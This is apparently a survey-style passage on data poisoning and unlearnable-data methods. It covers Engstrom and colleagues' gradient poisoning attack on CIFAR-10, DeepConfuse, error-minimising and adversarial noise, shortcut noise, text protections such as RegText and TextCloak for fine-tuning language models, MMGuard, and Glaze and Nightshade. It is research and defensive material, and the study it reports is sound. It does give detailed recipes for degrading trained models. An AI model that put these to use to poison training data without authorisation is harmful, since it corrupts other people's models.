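A parameter counts positively if it moves in the same direction both times and negatively if it reverses direction, and larger overall changes count for more. Suppose one parameter has the values 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 in the three models, and another has 2.0, 2.3 and 2.1. Their overall changes are 0.5 and 0.1, and the second parameter reverses direction, so the score is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.6, or about 0.67. The score is 1 if every parameter moves in the same direction both times, and it would be about 0 on average for three models with unrelated parameters.

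Engstrom and colleagues tried different versions of a small image network on CIFAR-10 and found several changes that made training smoother:

- They made the layers wider.
- They moved batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range, from after the activation function (the layer's nonlinear step) to before it.
- They scaled down the network's final output.

Batch size also affected the score. The poisoning attack used average pooling instead of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, because a tiny change can switch which value max pooling keeps. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, and in versions with higher scores, gradient steps could generally raise the validation loss further.

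### The attack on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues then tested the whole method as an attack, letting the attacker alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%). In each round, they computed the exact outer gradient on a sample of validation images, moved every pixel in the altered images by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss, and clipped the pixel values to the valid range. They measured the damage by training a new model from random parameters on reshuffled data.

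Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. This drop is larger than the benefit of the victim's extra layers, since a single-layer network trained on the clean data reaches 83%. Gradient cancelling, also restricted to valid images, lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

Engstrom and colleagues say this restriction explains why the drop was much smaller than the one reported in 2023. It may not be the full explanation, because clipping removed only about half of the damage on MNIST and the two CIFAR-10 experiments used different networks.

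The victim in the main test used the metasmooth version of the network, but a real attacker cannot choose how the victim trains. Engstrom and colleagues therefore put the same poisoned images into the training data of an ordinary version. That version's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the damage carried over. The two versions were closely related, so the test does not show how well the images would work on a very different network.

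A data owner couldn't use this attack directly as a protection, because it could change pixels by any amount within the valid range and could also alter the labels.

### Do deep networks resist poisoning?

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might resist poisoning, after their attack had no significant effect on a convolutional network. The 2025 attack used a larger share of poison, 2.5% instead of 1%, but also a far better gradient, and it lowered the target network's accuracy by 14 points. This suggests that the 2017 attack failed largely because it was weak. *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew* had already shown that small changes to training images could make deep networks produce errors chosen by the attacker.

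Deep networks do tolerate crude poisoning, so the earlier impression was partly right. In 2022, Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones, and a convolutional network lost only 0.07 points of accuracy. Optimised attacks on MNIST also did less damage to convolutional networks than to logistic regression. An auditor who tests a deep network only with random label flips could therefore greatly overestimate its safety.

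### What is still expensive

Each exact gradient requires several training runs, and the attack must finish one update before starting the next. With four segments and 1,024 training steps, 100 updates would take about 600 training runs. The backward pass adds more computation because it must differentiate through the gradient calculation inside each training step, which takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary gradient. The backward pass also lacks the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training, and the implementation by Engstrom and colleagues needs higher-precision arithmetic than large models often use.

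This takes a manageable amount of compute for a small image network, but too much for repeated training of a large language model. Engstrom and colleagues suggest computing the gradients on smaller models instead. Poisoning would then depend on the effect transferring from the small model to the large one.

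## Making an image dataset unlearnable

A data owner can change every photograph before publishing it, but only by an almost invisible amount. Researchers have found several ways to craft such changes, and the methods that need the least computing power no longer calculate an outer gradient.

### The owner's version of the two-level problem

An owner has $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and adds a small change $\delta_i$ to each image. The two-level problem becomes:

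$$\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, w)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss on one image, $\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value in image $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, usually 8/255. The lower line has no $D_{\text{tr}}$ because this trainer has only the owner's perturbed images. The trainer never sees the original images, and the owner can use them for validation.

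The labels stay correct, so the owner can raise the validation loss only by changing the images. In the one-parameter example, the attacker raised it to 0.73 with a wrong label and a freely chosen input. Suppose instead that the training data are a single image with input $x = 1$ and label 1, and the owner may change $x$ by at most 0.1. The trained parameter is $1/x$, so the best choice is $x = 0.9$, which raises the validation loss from 0 to only 0.006. The owner can have a much larger effect with photographs, because thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up.

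The problem is much larger for a whole image dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the owner has to choose about 154 million numbers.

### Training a noise generator against a simulated learner

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a second network to produce the changes. This generator takes an image and returns noise of the same size, and its last layer keeps the noise within the budget. Their method, DeepConfuse, works as follows:

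1. Start a new classifier with random parameters and train it on images with the generator's noise added. Record the classifier's parameters and the batch of images at every step.
2. Return to each recorded state, take one training step on the noisy batch, and measure the resulting classifier's loss on the clean versions of those images.
3. Differentiate through that one step, and adjust the generator to raise the loss.
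4. Repeat with a new classifier, 500 times in all.

This is truncation to a single training step. Feng and colleagues record the whole training run first because neither network converged when they updated the two in turn. A second version saves memory by updating a copy of the generator during the run and swapping it in at the end.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget just over 8/255, test accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%, where random guessing gives 10%. The classifier was a small network, so its accuracy on clean data was already low. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.32% to 0.25%, but the budget was nearly ten times as large, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On two classes of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

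Feng and colleagues then gave the trained classifiers only the noise. On CIFAR-10, the classifier found the correct label from the noise for 72.98% of the test images. It had learned to predict labels from the noise, which turned out to be an important clue to why these protections work.

### Aligning gradients across the whole dataset

In their 2021 work on proprietary data, Fowl and colleagues applied gradient alignment to all the owner's images, targeting the direction that makes a model trained on the clean images worse.

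The loss that defines "worse" is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With this loss, the images with the highest $p$ have the most influence on the target direction, whereas reversing the ordinary loss, $-\log p$, would give them little. For an image with $p = 0.99$, the slope with respect to the model's score for the correct label is 0.99 with this loss and 0.01 with the reversed one.

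Fowl and colleagues used 240 optimisation steps from each of eight random starts. On the full ImageNet collection, a budget of 8/255 lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 65.70% to 37.58%, and 16/255 lowered it to 27.49%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.16% to 36.83% when the victim trained in the way the owner expected. It fell only to 55.34% when the victim used the architecture the owner expected but trained it with independent, publicly available code.

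### Replacing training with a formula

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, avoided training steps by using a result about very wide neural networks. As the layers grow without limit, the average prediction of such networks after training for a time $t$ approaches a formula:

$$\bar{f}(t) = K_{\text{val,tr}}\, K_{\text{tr,tr}}^{-1} \left(I - e^{-\eta K_{\text{tr,tr}}\, t}\right) Y$$

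$Y$ contains the training labels, $\eta$ is the step size and $I$ is the identity matrix. $K_{\text{tr,tr}}$ contains the similarities between every pair of training images, and $K_{\text{val,tr}}$ contains those between validation and training images. The neural tangent kernel measures this similarity by how much a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. The network's parameters do not appear in the formula, so the owner can differentiate the validation loss directly with respect to the training images.

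In a model that predicts $wx$, the kernel is just the product of two inputs. With one training image of input $x$ and label 1, a validation input of 1 and a starting value of $w = 0$, the formula reduces to

$$\bar{f}(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-\eta x^2 t}}{x}$$

Doubling $x$ from 1 to 2 lowers the final prediction from 1, the correct answer, to 0.5, as the owner wants. But early in training, at $\eta t = 0.1$, the same change raises the prediction from 0.095 to 0.165, which is closer to the correct answer. A change that harms a fully trained model can help one whose training stops early, so the owner has to decide which $t$ to attack.

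This choice made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, noise crafted for $t = 8$ lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.92% to 33.29%. Noise crafted for unlimited training lowered it only to 81.45%, because training in practice stops long before that noise takes full effect.

Inverting the similarity table takes a lot of computation. For the 42,500 images that Yuan and Wu protected, the table would have about 1.8 billion entries, so they divided the images into blocks and solved each block separately. Larger blocks protected the images much better. With a simpler version of the kernel, ResNet-18 reached 89.78% accuracy when they treated each image alone, 80.34% with blocks of 100, and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. Noise chosen for each image alone does little, and the protection depends on the combined effect of changes to many images.

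The whole calculation took 5 hours, compared with 5 to 7 days for DeepConfuse. In the same tests, DeepConfuse left ResNet-18 at 41.10% accuracy. The kernel method does less well in later comparisons. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) concludes that several methods protect images better, including DeepConfuse and the error-minimising noise described next.

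### Making the images too easy

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, dropped the validation loss altogether. Their owner solves

$$\min_{w} \; \min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, w)$$

The model and the noise now have the same aim, a low training loss, and nothing in the formula asks for a bad model. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

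1. Start a new ResNet-18 and train it for 10 steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Adjust the noise on every image in 20 small steps that lower the network's loss, keeping within the budget.
3. Repeat until the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images.

Test accuracy fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. Crafting the noise took about 60% as long as training one ordinary model.

Huang and colleagues explain this by saying that an image with almost no loss leaves a model with "nothing" to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss is near zero for the network that the owner used, while the trainer starts with a new network whose loss is high at first. The new network does learn something, and the DeepConfuse experiment suggests that it learns the noise.

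The limited training of the owner's network probably matters for the same reason. If the network already recognised cats well, the easiest way to lower its loss would be to make each cat image look more like a cat, which would help the trainer. A nearly random network responds to arbitrary patterns instead. The noise exaggerates those patterns, the network learns them, and each round strengthens the link between the patterns and the label.

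The owner can also give all images of a class the same noise. This takes about 10% of one training run and lowered accuracy further, to 16.42%. But anyone who finds the original of one protected image can subtract it from the protected version to recover the noise, then remove that noise from every image in the class.

Huang and colleagues also protected the photographs of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575 people. They made the noise with photographs of 100 other people, so they did not need the rest of the dataset. A face recognition model trained on the resulting dataset identified 16% of clean photographs of the protected people, compared with 86% for everyone else. However, the model was still good at deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It had learned how to tell faces apart from photographs of the 10,525 unprotected people, and could apply that to the 50 protected people.

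### Making the images too hard

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the reverse. They trained a model on clean data, left it fixed, and changed each image to make that model's loss as high as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i;\, w^{*})$$

Researchers use the same method to make adversarial examples, which fool a trained model at test time. The only difference is that the owner publishes the altered images as training data with their correct labels. A second version pushes every image towards one chosen wrong class, for example all dogs towards "cat".

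With 250 small steps per image, this lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. Four other architectures had accuracies between 6% and 11%, although the owner had used only ResNet-18. In the same comparison, accuracy was 19.85% with error-minimising noise, 31.10% with DeepConfuse and 53.67% with gradient alignment.

Huang and colleagues had already tried error-maximising noise of this kind and found that networks trained on it still learned well. They used only 20 steps per image, which may explain the different result. Fowl and colleagues also randomly transformed the images while crafting the noise, so that it would still work when images were transformed during training, as they commonly are.

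On ImageNet, noise that only maximised the loss left accuracy at 36.63%, while noise that pushed each class towards its own wrong class reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that without a fixed target, the noise pushes many of the 1,000 classes towards the same few wrong ones. The network can then infer little about an image's label from the noise, and can ignore it.

### Why opposite objectives can both work

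The two methods have opposite effects only on the owner's model. Fowl and colleagues found that new networks fitted the supposedly hard images with over 99.9% accuracy but classified only 6 to 11% of the clean originals correctly. Both kinds of protected image are easy for the trainer to fit, but the features that make them easy are missing or reversed in clean photographs.

Extending the one-parameter example to a model with two inputs shows both cases. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In clean photographs, $x_1$ is a real feature that equals the label, 1 or −1, and $x_2$ is always 0. Training on these photographs with both weights starting at zero gives $w_1 = 1$, and every prediction is correct.

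- **Adding an easy cue.** The owner sets $x_2$ to three times the label. Gradient descent from zero now ends at $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 0.3$, which fits the protected data perfectly. On a clean photograph with label 1, the prediction is only 0.1. The network has barely learned the real feature, because the added one did most of the work.
- **Reversing a real cue.** The owner changes $x_1$ from the label to its opposite. Training gives $w_1 = -1$, which again fits perfectly, and the prediction for the clean photograph is −1.

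Invisible noise can produce an input of 3 because many tiny changes can add up. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total of about 96 if a model weights each value by 1 or −1 to match the sign of the noise.

In experiments too, networks trained on error-minimising noise do somewhat better than guessing, while those trained on adversarial examples do worse, so their errors must be systematic. If the owner alters dog photographs to make a model classify them as cats, a network trained on those photographs labels clean images of cats as dogs, because it has learned to associate the faint but real cat features in the noise with the label "dog". When Fowl and colleagues gave each protected image the label that the owner's model assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

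An accuracy of 6% is therefore not necessarily safer for the owner than 10%. A network that consistently swaps classes has learned to tell them apart, and a trainer with a few clean labelled images might be able to work out the swaps and reverse them.

### Shortcuts made without a model

The added cue in the example is a shortcut, an easily learned artificial pattern that predicts the training label and is absent from clean test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) that all the main protections work by creating shortcuts. They tested whether a linear classifier could predict the label from each method's noise alone, without the images. If it can, the noise is linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell the classes apart.

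The classifier fitted 100% of the noise from DeepConfuse, the neural tangent kernel, error minimisation and adversarial examples with chosen wrong classes. It fitted 91.5% of the noise from adversarial examples without chosen classes, but only 49.9% of the clean images.

To test whether the property found in successful noise causes the damage, Yu and colleagues made noise with only that property. For each class, they picked a random corner of a many-dimensional cube, scattered points around it, and turned each point into a grid of coloured squares, each 8 pixels wide. They then made the grids faint and added one to each image of the class. Generating this noise requires only the images' labels, not the images themselves.

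A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images reached 13.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, lower than with error-minimising noise. Making the noise took less than 3 seconds without a GPU, compared with about an hour on a GPU for error-minimising noise or adversarial examples. When Yu and colleagues replaced the squares with independent values for each pixel, the cropping and flipping that trainers routinely apply defeated the protection.

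The limits on the noise differed slightly. Yu and colleagues limited the root-mean-square change across an image to 6/255, so single pixels could change by more than 8/255. But noise generated without using any images or networks worked about as well as noise that took days to optimise. This is strong evidence that a simple shortcut is enough to make a dataset unlearnable.

### A shortcut that a linear model can't read

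Not every protection needs linearly separable noise. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives autoregressive noise as a counterexample. A fixed rule for each class generates every pixel of this noise from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of the noise, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Networks trained on images with this noise still fail, and in a 2026 comparison ResNet-18 reached 17.57% accuracy.

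A row of four pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the first value is either 1 or −1. Under the rule for cats, each later value is the opposite of the previous value. Under the rule for dogs, each later value repeats the previous value.

| Class | Starting at 1 | Starting at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| Dog | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |

No weighted sum of the four values can separate the classes, because each class contains a pattern and its negative. But adding neighbouring values gives 0 everywhere for cats, and 2 or −2 everywhere for dogs. The convolutional layers of image networks compute such local sums, so they can learn the rule easily. The shortcut explanation still holds if "easy" means easy for the trainer's network, but it is then harder to test in advance.

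Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also challenged the assumption that networks learn only the shortcut. They took networks trained on protected images, kept everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. As a baseline, they did the same with an untrained network.

| Training data | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 35.97% |
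| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per class | 34.09% |
| Error-minimising noise, one pattern per image | 39.56% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 57.12% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Adversarial examples | 69.99% |

Networks trained on adversarial examples had clearly learned useful information about the photographs, as the relabelling test also suggests. On this evidence, error-minimising noise is the better choice for an owner worried about any information leaking out. But training on adversarial examples is not a practical way to recover the data's value. In the experiments by Fowl and colleagues, a network trained only on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, also 5,000 images, reached 82.30% accuracy.

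### How much of the effect needs a deep network?

If a shortcut is enough, the owner may not need a deep surrogate model. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested this with a method that uses only a linear classifier. They train the classifier $f$ on the clean images and then choose the noise for each image to minimise

$$\lambda\,\text{CE}\big(f(\delta),\, y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{KL}\big(f(x - \delta),\, \text{uniform}\big)$$

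The first term, cross-entropy, is small when the classifier can predict the label from the noise alone. The second measures how far the classifier's output for the protected image is from a uniform distribution over the classes, so minimising it hides whatever a linear model could learn from the photograph. The owner publishes $x - \delta$. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the shortcut.

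Crafting the noise for CIFAR-10 took 40.53 seconds, and ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.11% to 12.77%. The other four architectures scored between 14% and 20%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, all five scored below 4%.

Liu and colleagues also compared methods using the same training procedure. Noise from the linear classifier reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.87%, compared with 19.11% for adversarial examples and 24.82% for error-minimising noise. One method based on deep networks reduced it further, to 8.94%, but took more than seven hours to craft the noise. By this measure, almost all of the drop in accuracy can be achieved without a deep surrogate.

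The surrogate may still help by making the shortcut harder to remove, even if it is a very simple model. Yu and colleagues' synthetic squares need no model, but converting the images to greyscale raised accuracy from 23.92% to 82.79%. With the linear classifier's noise, accuracy after the same conversion was only 17.01%.

To see what the trained networks had learned, Liu and colleagues added the noise from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. Networks trained on the group's own noise gave the noise's label 96.36% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. Networks trained on autoregressive noise did so 99.52% of the time. The rate was only 17.97% for a variant of error-minimising noise designed to resist adversarial training, so not every protection works through noise that networks can classify independently of the image.

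Liu and colleagues propose that all these protections make deep networks behave more like linear ones. They found that networks trained on half-protected data are easier to fool with a single-step attack that relies on a model being roughly linear. With the smallest attack, all eight protections they tested increased the loss of accuracy by 10 to 25 points. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because a network can be easy to fool for other reasons. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the result for autoregressive noise, which produced one of the largest increases even though a linear model can barely detect it.

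### When the trainer also has clean images

Nearly all the accuracies so far come from trainers who had only protected images. Some experiments gave the trainer clean images as well.

Huang and colleagues trained a network on 40% of CIFAR-10 without noise and reached 89.77% accuracy. Adding the other 60% with error-minimising noise raised this to 91.90%, while adding the same images without noise would have given 94.95%. The trainer therefore still got about two-fifths of the possible accuracy gain. Adversarial examples protected the data better in a similar test, in which half the images were clean. Adding the protected half lowered accuracy from 92.48% to 92.20%.

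Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of extra protected images against that of extra clean images, instead of in percentage points. With their method, adding 45,000 protected images helped less than adding 5,000 clean ones.

They also offer an explanation for why protected images neither help nor harm much. They measured the training gradients of the clean and protected images and found them almost perpendicular. If the clean images' gradient is (1, 0) and the protected images' is (0, 1), a batch with equal numbers of each has an average gradient of (0.5, 0.5), and the training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The loss on clean images then falls half as fast per step as with clean images alone, but the protected images don't raise it. The gains with error-minimising noise suggest that this is only approximately true.

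### Comparing the methods

The table gives the time needed to craft noise for CIFAR-10 and the accuracy of ResNet-18 after training on the images with that noise added. The results in the retest column come from the common training procedure of Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Differentiates through training? | What the owner needs | Time | Accuracy, earlier tests or original paper | Accuracy, retest |
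|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | Yes, one step at a time | Images and labels | 5–7 days | 31–41% | Not tested |
| Gradient alignment | No | A model trained on clean data, and its gradient over a large clean dataset | Not reported | 55% | Not tested |
| Neural tangent kernel | Through a formula for training | Images and labels, some held back for validation | 5 hours | 33% | 30% |
| Error-minimising noise | No | Images and labels | 28–58 minutes | 20% | 25% |
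| Adversarial examples, chosen wrong classes | No | A model trained on clean data | 1–11 hours | 7% | 19% |
| Synthetic squares | No | Labels only | Under 3 seconds | 14% | 24% |
| Linear classifier | No | Images and labels | 41 seconds | 13% | 13% |

The times come from different machines and settings, and the range of times for adversarial examples shows how much these matter. The accuracies also depend on the test. Adversarial examples did much worse in the retest than in the original paper. The synthetic squares also did worse in the retest, possibly in part because they had a tighter budget.

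The knowledge column matters most to an owner who keeps receiving new images. Error-minimising noise with a separate pattern for each image needs the whole collection at once, because the method optimises the network and the noise together. With adversarial examples or the linear classifier, the owner trains one model and can then protect each new image as it arrives.

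## Protecting text, artwork and model outputs

Photographs are easier to protect than text. A pixel can change by 8/255 without anyone noticing, and every photograph in the standard tests has a class label that a shortcut can predict. Text can't be changed in such small steps, and swapping even one word can change what a sentence means. Many texts used to train language models also have open-ended answers instead of labels. The trainer usually starts from a pretrained model that can already do much of the task, so protection is measured against the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, as in *Train in Vain*.

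### Swapping and inserting words

Language models represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the training loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, used this gradient to adapt error-minimising noise to text. If a word with embedding $e_w$ gives way to one with embedding $e_s$, the loss changes by roughly

$$(e_s - e_w)\cdot \nabla_{e_w}\ell$$

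Suppose "fine" has the embedding (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.2, −0.4). Replacing it with "good", at (1.2, 0.1), would leave the loss unchanged. Replacing it with "sunny", at (0.5, 0.9), would lower the loss by about 0.46, so the search ranks "sunny" higher. The formula assumes a small change in the embedding, but swapping words makes a larger one. In one check on an untrained network, the swaps lowered the loss by 0.0098, when the formula had predicted 0.0004. The predicted direction was right, which is enough to find useful swaps.

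Li and colleagues allowed one word swap per text, and alternated between searching for the swap and training a small network. For film reviews, they also required the new word to resemble the old one. When the limit was loose, "charming" could be replaced with "award-winning". Under a strict limit, it became "lovely", but the reviews were then hard to make unlearnable.

The alternation was unnecessary for classification. Swaps chosen against the untrained network protected film reviews and news articles better than those chosen later, because different classes received entirely different words. In each news category, five words accounted for at least 91% of the swaps. The words chosen using the gradient formed a shortcut that a person could write by hand.

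Li and colleagues then ended positive reviews with "!" and negative ones with "@". Such symbols also worked on BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters. In one test, 95% of the reviews carried a symbol. Adding these reviews to the clean 5% raised accuracy by 1%, while adding the same reviews without symbols raised it by 6%. However, a trainer who notices the symbols can delete them.

RegText, which Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) introduced in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, uses word counts instead of gradients. It gives each word $w$ a score for each label $y$ and inserts the top-scoring words at random places in texts with that label:

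$$\log_2\frac{p(w,y)^3}{p(w)\,p(y)} - 2\log_2(1+F_w)$$

Here $F_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs, and $p(w,y)$ is the proportion of all words in the dataset that are $w$ in a text labelled $y$. Java and colleagues describe the method as picking rare words that go with a label, such as a film director's name. But with these settings, the score reduces to $3\log_2 s + 2\log_2\frac{F_w}{1+F_w}$ plus a constant, where $s$ is the share of the word's occurrences that have label $y$. Leaving out the constant, a name that occurs ten times, always in positive reviews, scores −0.3. If "good" occurs 1,000 times, 70% of them in positive reviews, it scores −1.5. The score is therefore high mainly for words that occur with only one label, which few common words do.

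On film reviews, fine-tuning on the protected text made five of six models less accurate. GPT-4o-mini fell from 91.6% to 87.5%, whereas clean reviews would have raised it to 97.8%. The protection was much weaker on a mixture of sentiment tasks, where five of the six models improved. One version of Mistral 7B gained 42.5 points, compared with the 50.6 it would have gained from clean data.

The choice of words also mattered less than these results suggest. On the same mixture, Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.3 points from clean text, 20.3 from text with random words inserted, and 12.5 from text protected with RegText. Inserting random words therefore caused more than half of the reduction that RegText did.

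### Rewarding rewrites that spoil training

In July 2026, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, extended protection to questions without a fixed set of labels. They train one language model to rewrite the questions and use trial fine-tuning to judge the rewrites:

1. The rewriting model, initially Llama 3 8B, receives a batch of questions and answers and writes four versions of it. Only the questions may change.
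2. A surrogate, Qwen3-8B, takes one fine-tuning step on each version, starting from the same parameters each time.
3. The surrogate's loss on a few clean validation questions, usually eight, becomes the version's reward. A version loses reward if its meaning strays too far from the original, or if a small language model finds its wording much less probable.
4. An update to the rewriting model makes versions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

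For example, suppose the four versions raise the validation loss by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The last has a similarity to the original of only 0.5, which is 0.4 below the minimum of 0.9, so its reward falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The average reward is then 0.2, so the update favours the second version, discourages the first, and leaves the other two alone.

This is still the two-level problem, but the reward replaces the outer gradient. No derivative passes through the fine-tuning step, so it doesn't matter that words are discrete. However, each trial measures only the total harm, not which words caused it, so the method needs many trials. Each trial is also as short as the single step in DeepConfuse, so it can miss effects that build up later. Training the rewriting model took 1.4 to 20 hours on one GPU, depending on the dataset. The model could then protect each question in 0.1 to 1.6 seconds.

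The main test fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the same model as the surrogate, which is the easiest case for the owner.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | Protected fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
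| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |

The protected text badly damaged the model's performance on ARC-Challenge and MedQA, although a later comparison in the paper gives 42.7% for ARC-Challenge instead of 37.7%. The trainer still got 13.8 of the possible 17.8 points on MATH and 7.2 of 12.7 on RACE. The HumanEval test has only 32 problems, which is too few to distinguish 72.9% from 74.0%.

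It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the trial fine-tuning. An untrained rewriting model, which only paraphrases, lowered accuracy on MATH to 36.3%, and training it lowered accuracy by less than two more percentage points. On MedQA, a rewriting model rewarded only for preserving meaning and fluency lowered accuracy to 47.0%. Zhao and colleagues regard the reward for damage as the key signal. This fits the results on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy was 74.4% without that reward and 42.7% with it, but most of the effect on MedQA must have another cause.

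The protection carried over to the other eight models, each tested on some of the datasets, and lowered their scores by between 1.3 and 46.9 points. Some of these drops are hard to interpret. Qwen3-14B fell from 55.6% to 16.5% on MMLU-Pro, but adding five random tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of each question lowered its score even further, to 12.3%. Phi-4 scored 18.6% on ARC-Challenge before any fine-tuning, worse than guessing among four options. The scores may partly reflect whether a model answers in the expected format.

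Zhao and colleagues also tested methods that trainers might use if they suspect that the text is protected. These were changing capitals to lower case, removing punctuation or extra spaces, paraphrasing the questions, and adversarial training, which exposes the model to deliberately perturbed inputs. Adversarial training weakened the protection most, but none of the methods removed it.

Diluting the protected data with clean data did not help much either. When clean questions from a similar dataset made up 80% of the training data, accuracy still fell from 91.2% to 40.8% on ARC-Challenge and from 62.7% to 32.0% on MedQA. The trainer would do far better to discard the protected 20%, which is what the owner wants.

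The rewritten questions remained readable. Human and AI raters scored their usefulness at 2.91 out of 3, compared with 2.99 for the originals. In one mathematics problem, the only visible change was the added phrase "After locating the other endpoint".

All of these experiments used pairs of questions and answers. A novel or a newspaper article has no such pairs, and a model trained directly on the text is trained to predict every word. Engstrom and colleagues suggest using their exact outer gradient to alter web text so that nobody can train on it without permission, but they do not test this. The text's owner would have to repeat the training run many times and turn the gradient into changes of whole words. Engstrom and colleagues did solve a related problem, choosing how many copies of each of 270,679 instruction examples to train on. They computed the gradient for continuous weights,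 then moved the whole-number counts up or down by one. A similar method might work for words, although every position in a text has tens of thousands of alternatives.

### Images with questions attached

A trainer who collects images and text together can learn from either. In *To See is Not to Learn*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that protecting only one can help the trainer. On questions about everyday scenes, a version of Llama 3.2 scored 56.6% after fine-tuning on clean data and 61.4% after fine-tuning on data with noise added only to the images.

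MMGuard adds error-minimising noise to the image and inserts a few words into the question. It shortlists words using the embedding gradient, then runs the surrogate on each candidate. The second step is necessary because an inserted word can change how the tokeniser splits the neighbouring text.

MMGuard also acts on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the answer. It chooses the noise and the inserted words so that the surrogate's answers depend on those words and on the most heavily altered parts of the image, which are shortcuts that clean data lack.

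Zhao and colleagues used two surrogate models to design the changes and tested them on five other models. Accuracy fell on all six datasets, but by less than ten points on each. On questions about documents, Gemma 3 scored 51.0% before fine-tuning, 67.0% after fine-tuning on clean data and 60.5% after fine-tuning on protected data, so the trainer still got more than half of the gain. Cleaning both the images and the text reduced the drop in accuracy to less than four points.

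Readers also noticed the inserted words. The questions' naturalness score fell from 2.86 to about 2.0 out of 3, and the score for how easily a person could answer them fell from 2.73 to 2.33. TextCloak's rewriting model disguised its changes much better.

### Portraits and artwork

Image generators create a different risk, because someone can use them to make new pictures of a person from a few photographs, or to imitate an artist from a few paintings. Most are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images. DreamBooth fine-tunes such a model on a handful of photographs so that it can generate pictures of a particular person.

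Anti-DreamBooth (2023) simulates this fine-tuning. It alternates between training a surrogate generator for a few steps and making small, bounded changes to the photographs that raise the surrogate's error at removing noise. If the protection works, a generator fine-tuned on the published photographs produces distorted portraits. MetaCloak (2024) uses several surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning, much as *MetaPoison* did for classifiers. It also transforms the photographs at random while crafting the changes, which makes the protection more likely to survive blurring or cropping. Neither method can prevent fine-tuning on unprotected photographs of the same person that are already online.

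Glaze (2023) and Nightshade (2024), both from the University of Chicago, do without simulated fine-tuning. They use an image encoder $\Phi$, a network that turns a picture into a list of features, and solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_{\text{target}})\rVert^2$$

subject to a limit on visible change. For Glaze, the target is the artist's own picture redrawn in another style. A charcoal portrait might keep its appearance but acquire the features of an oil painting, so a generator trained on it associates the artist's name with the wrong style. Nightshade changes the subject instead. A picture captioned "dog" might acquire the features of a cat, and a generator trained on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

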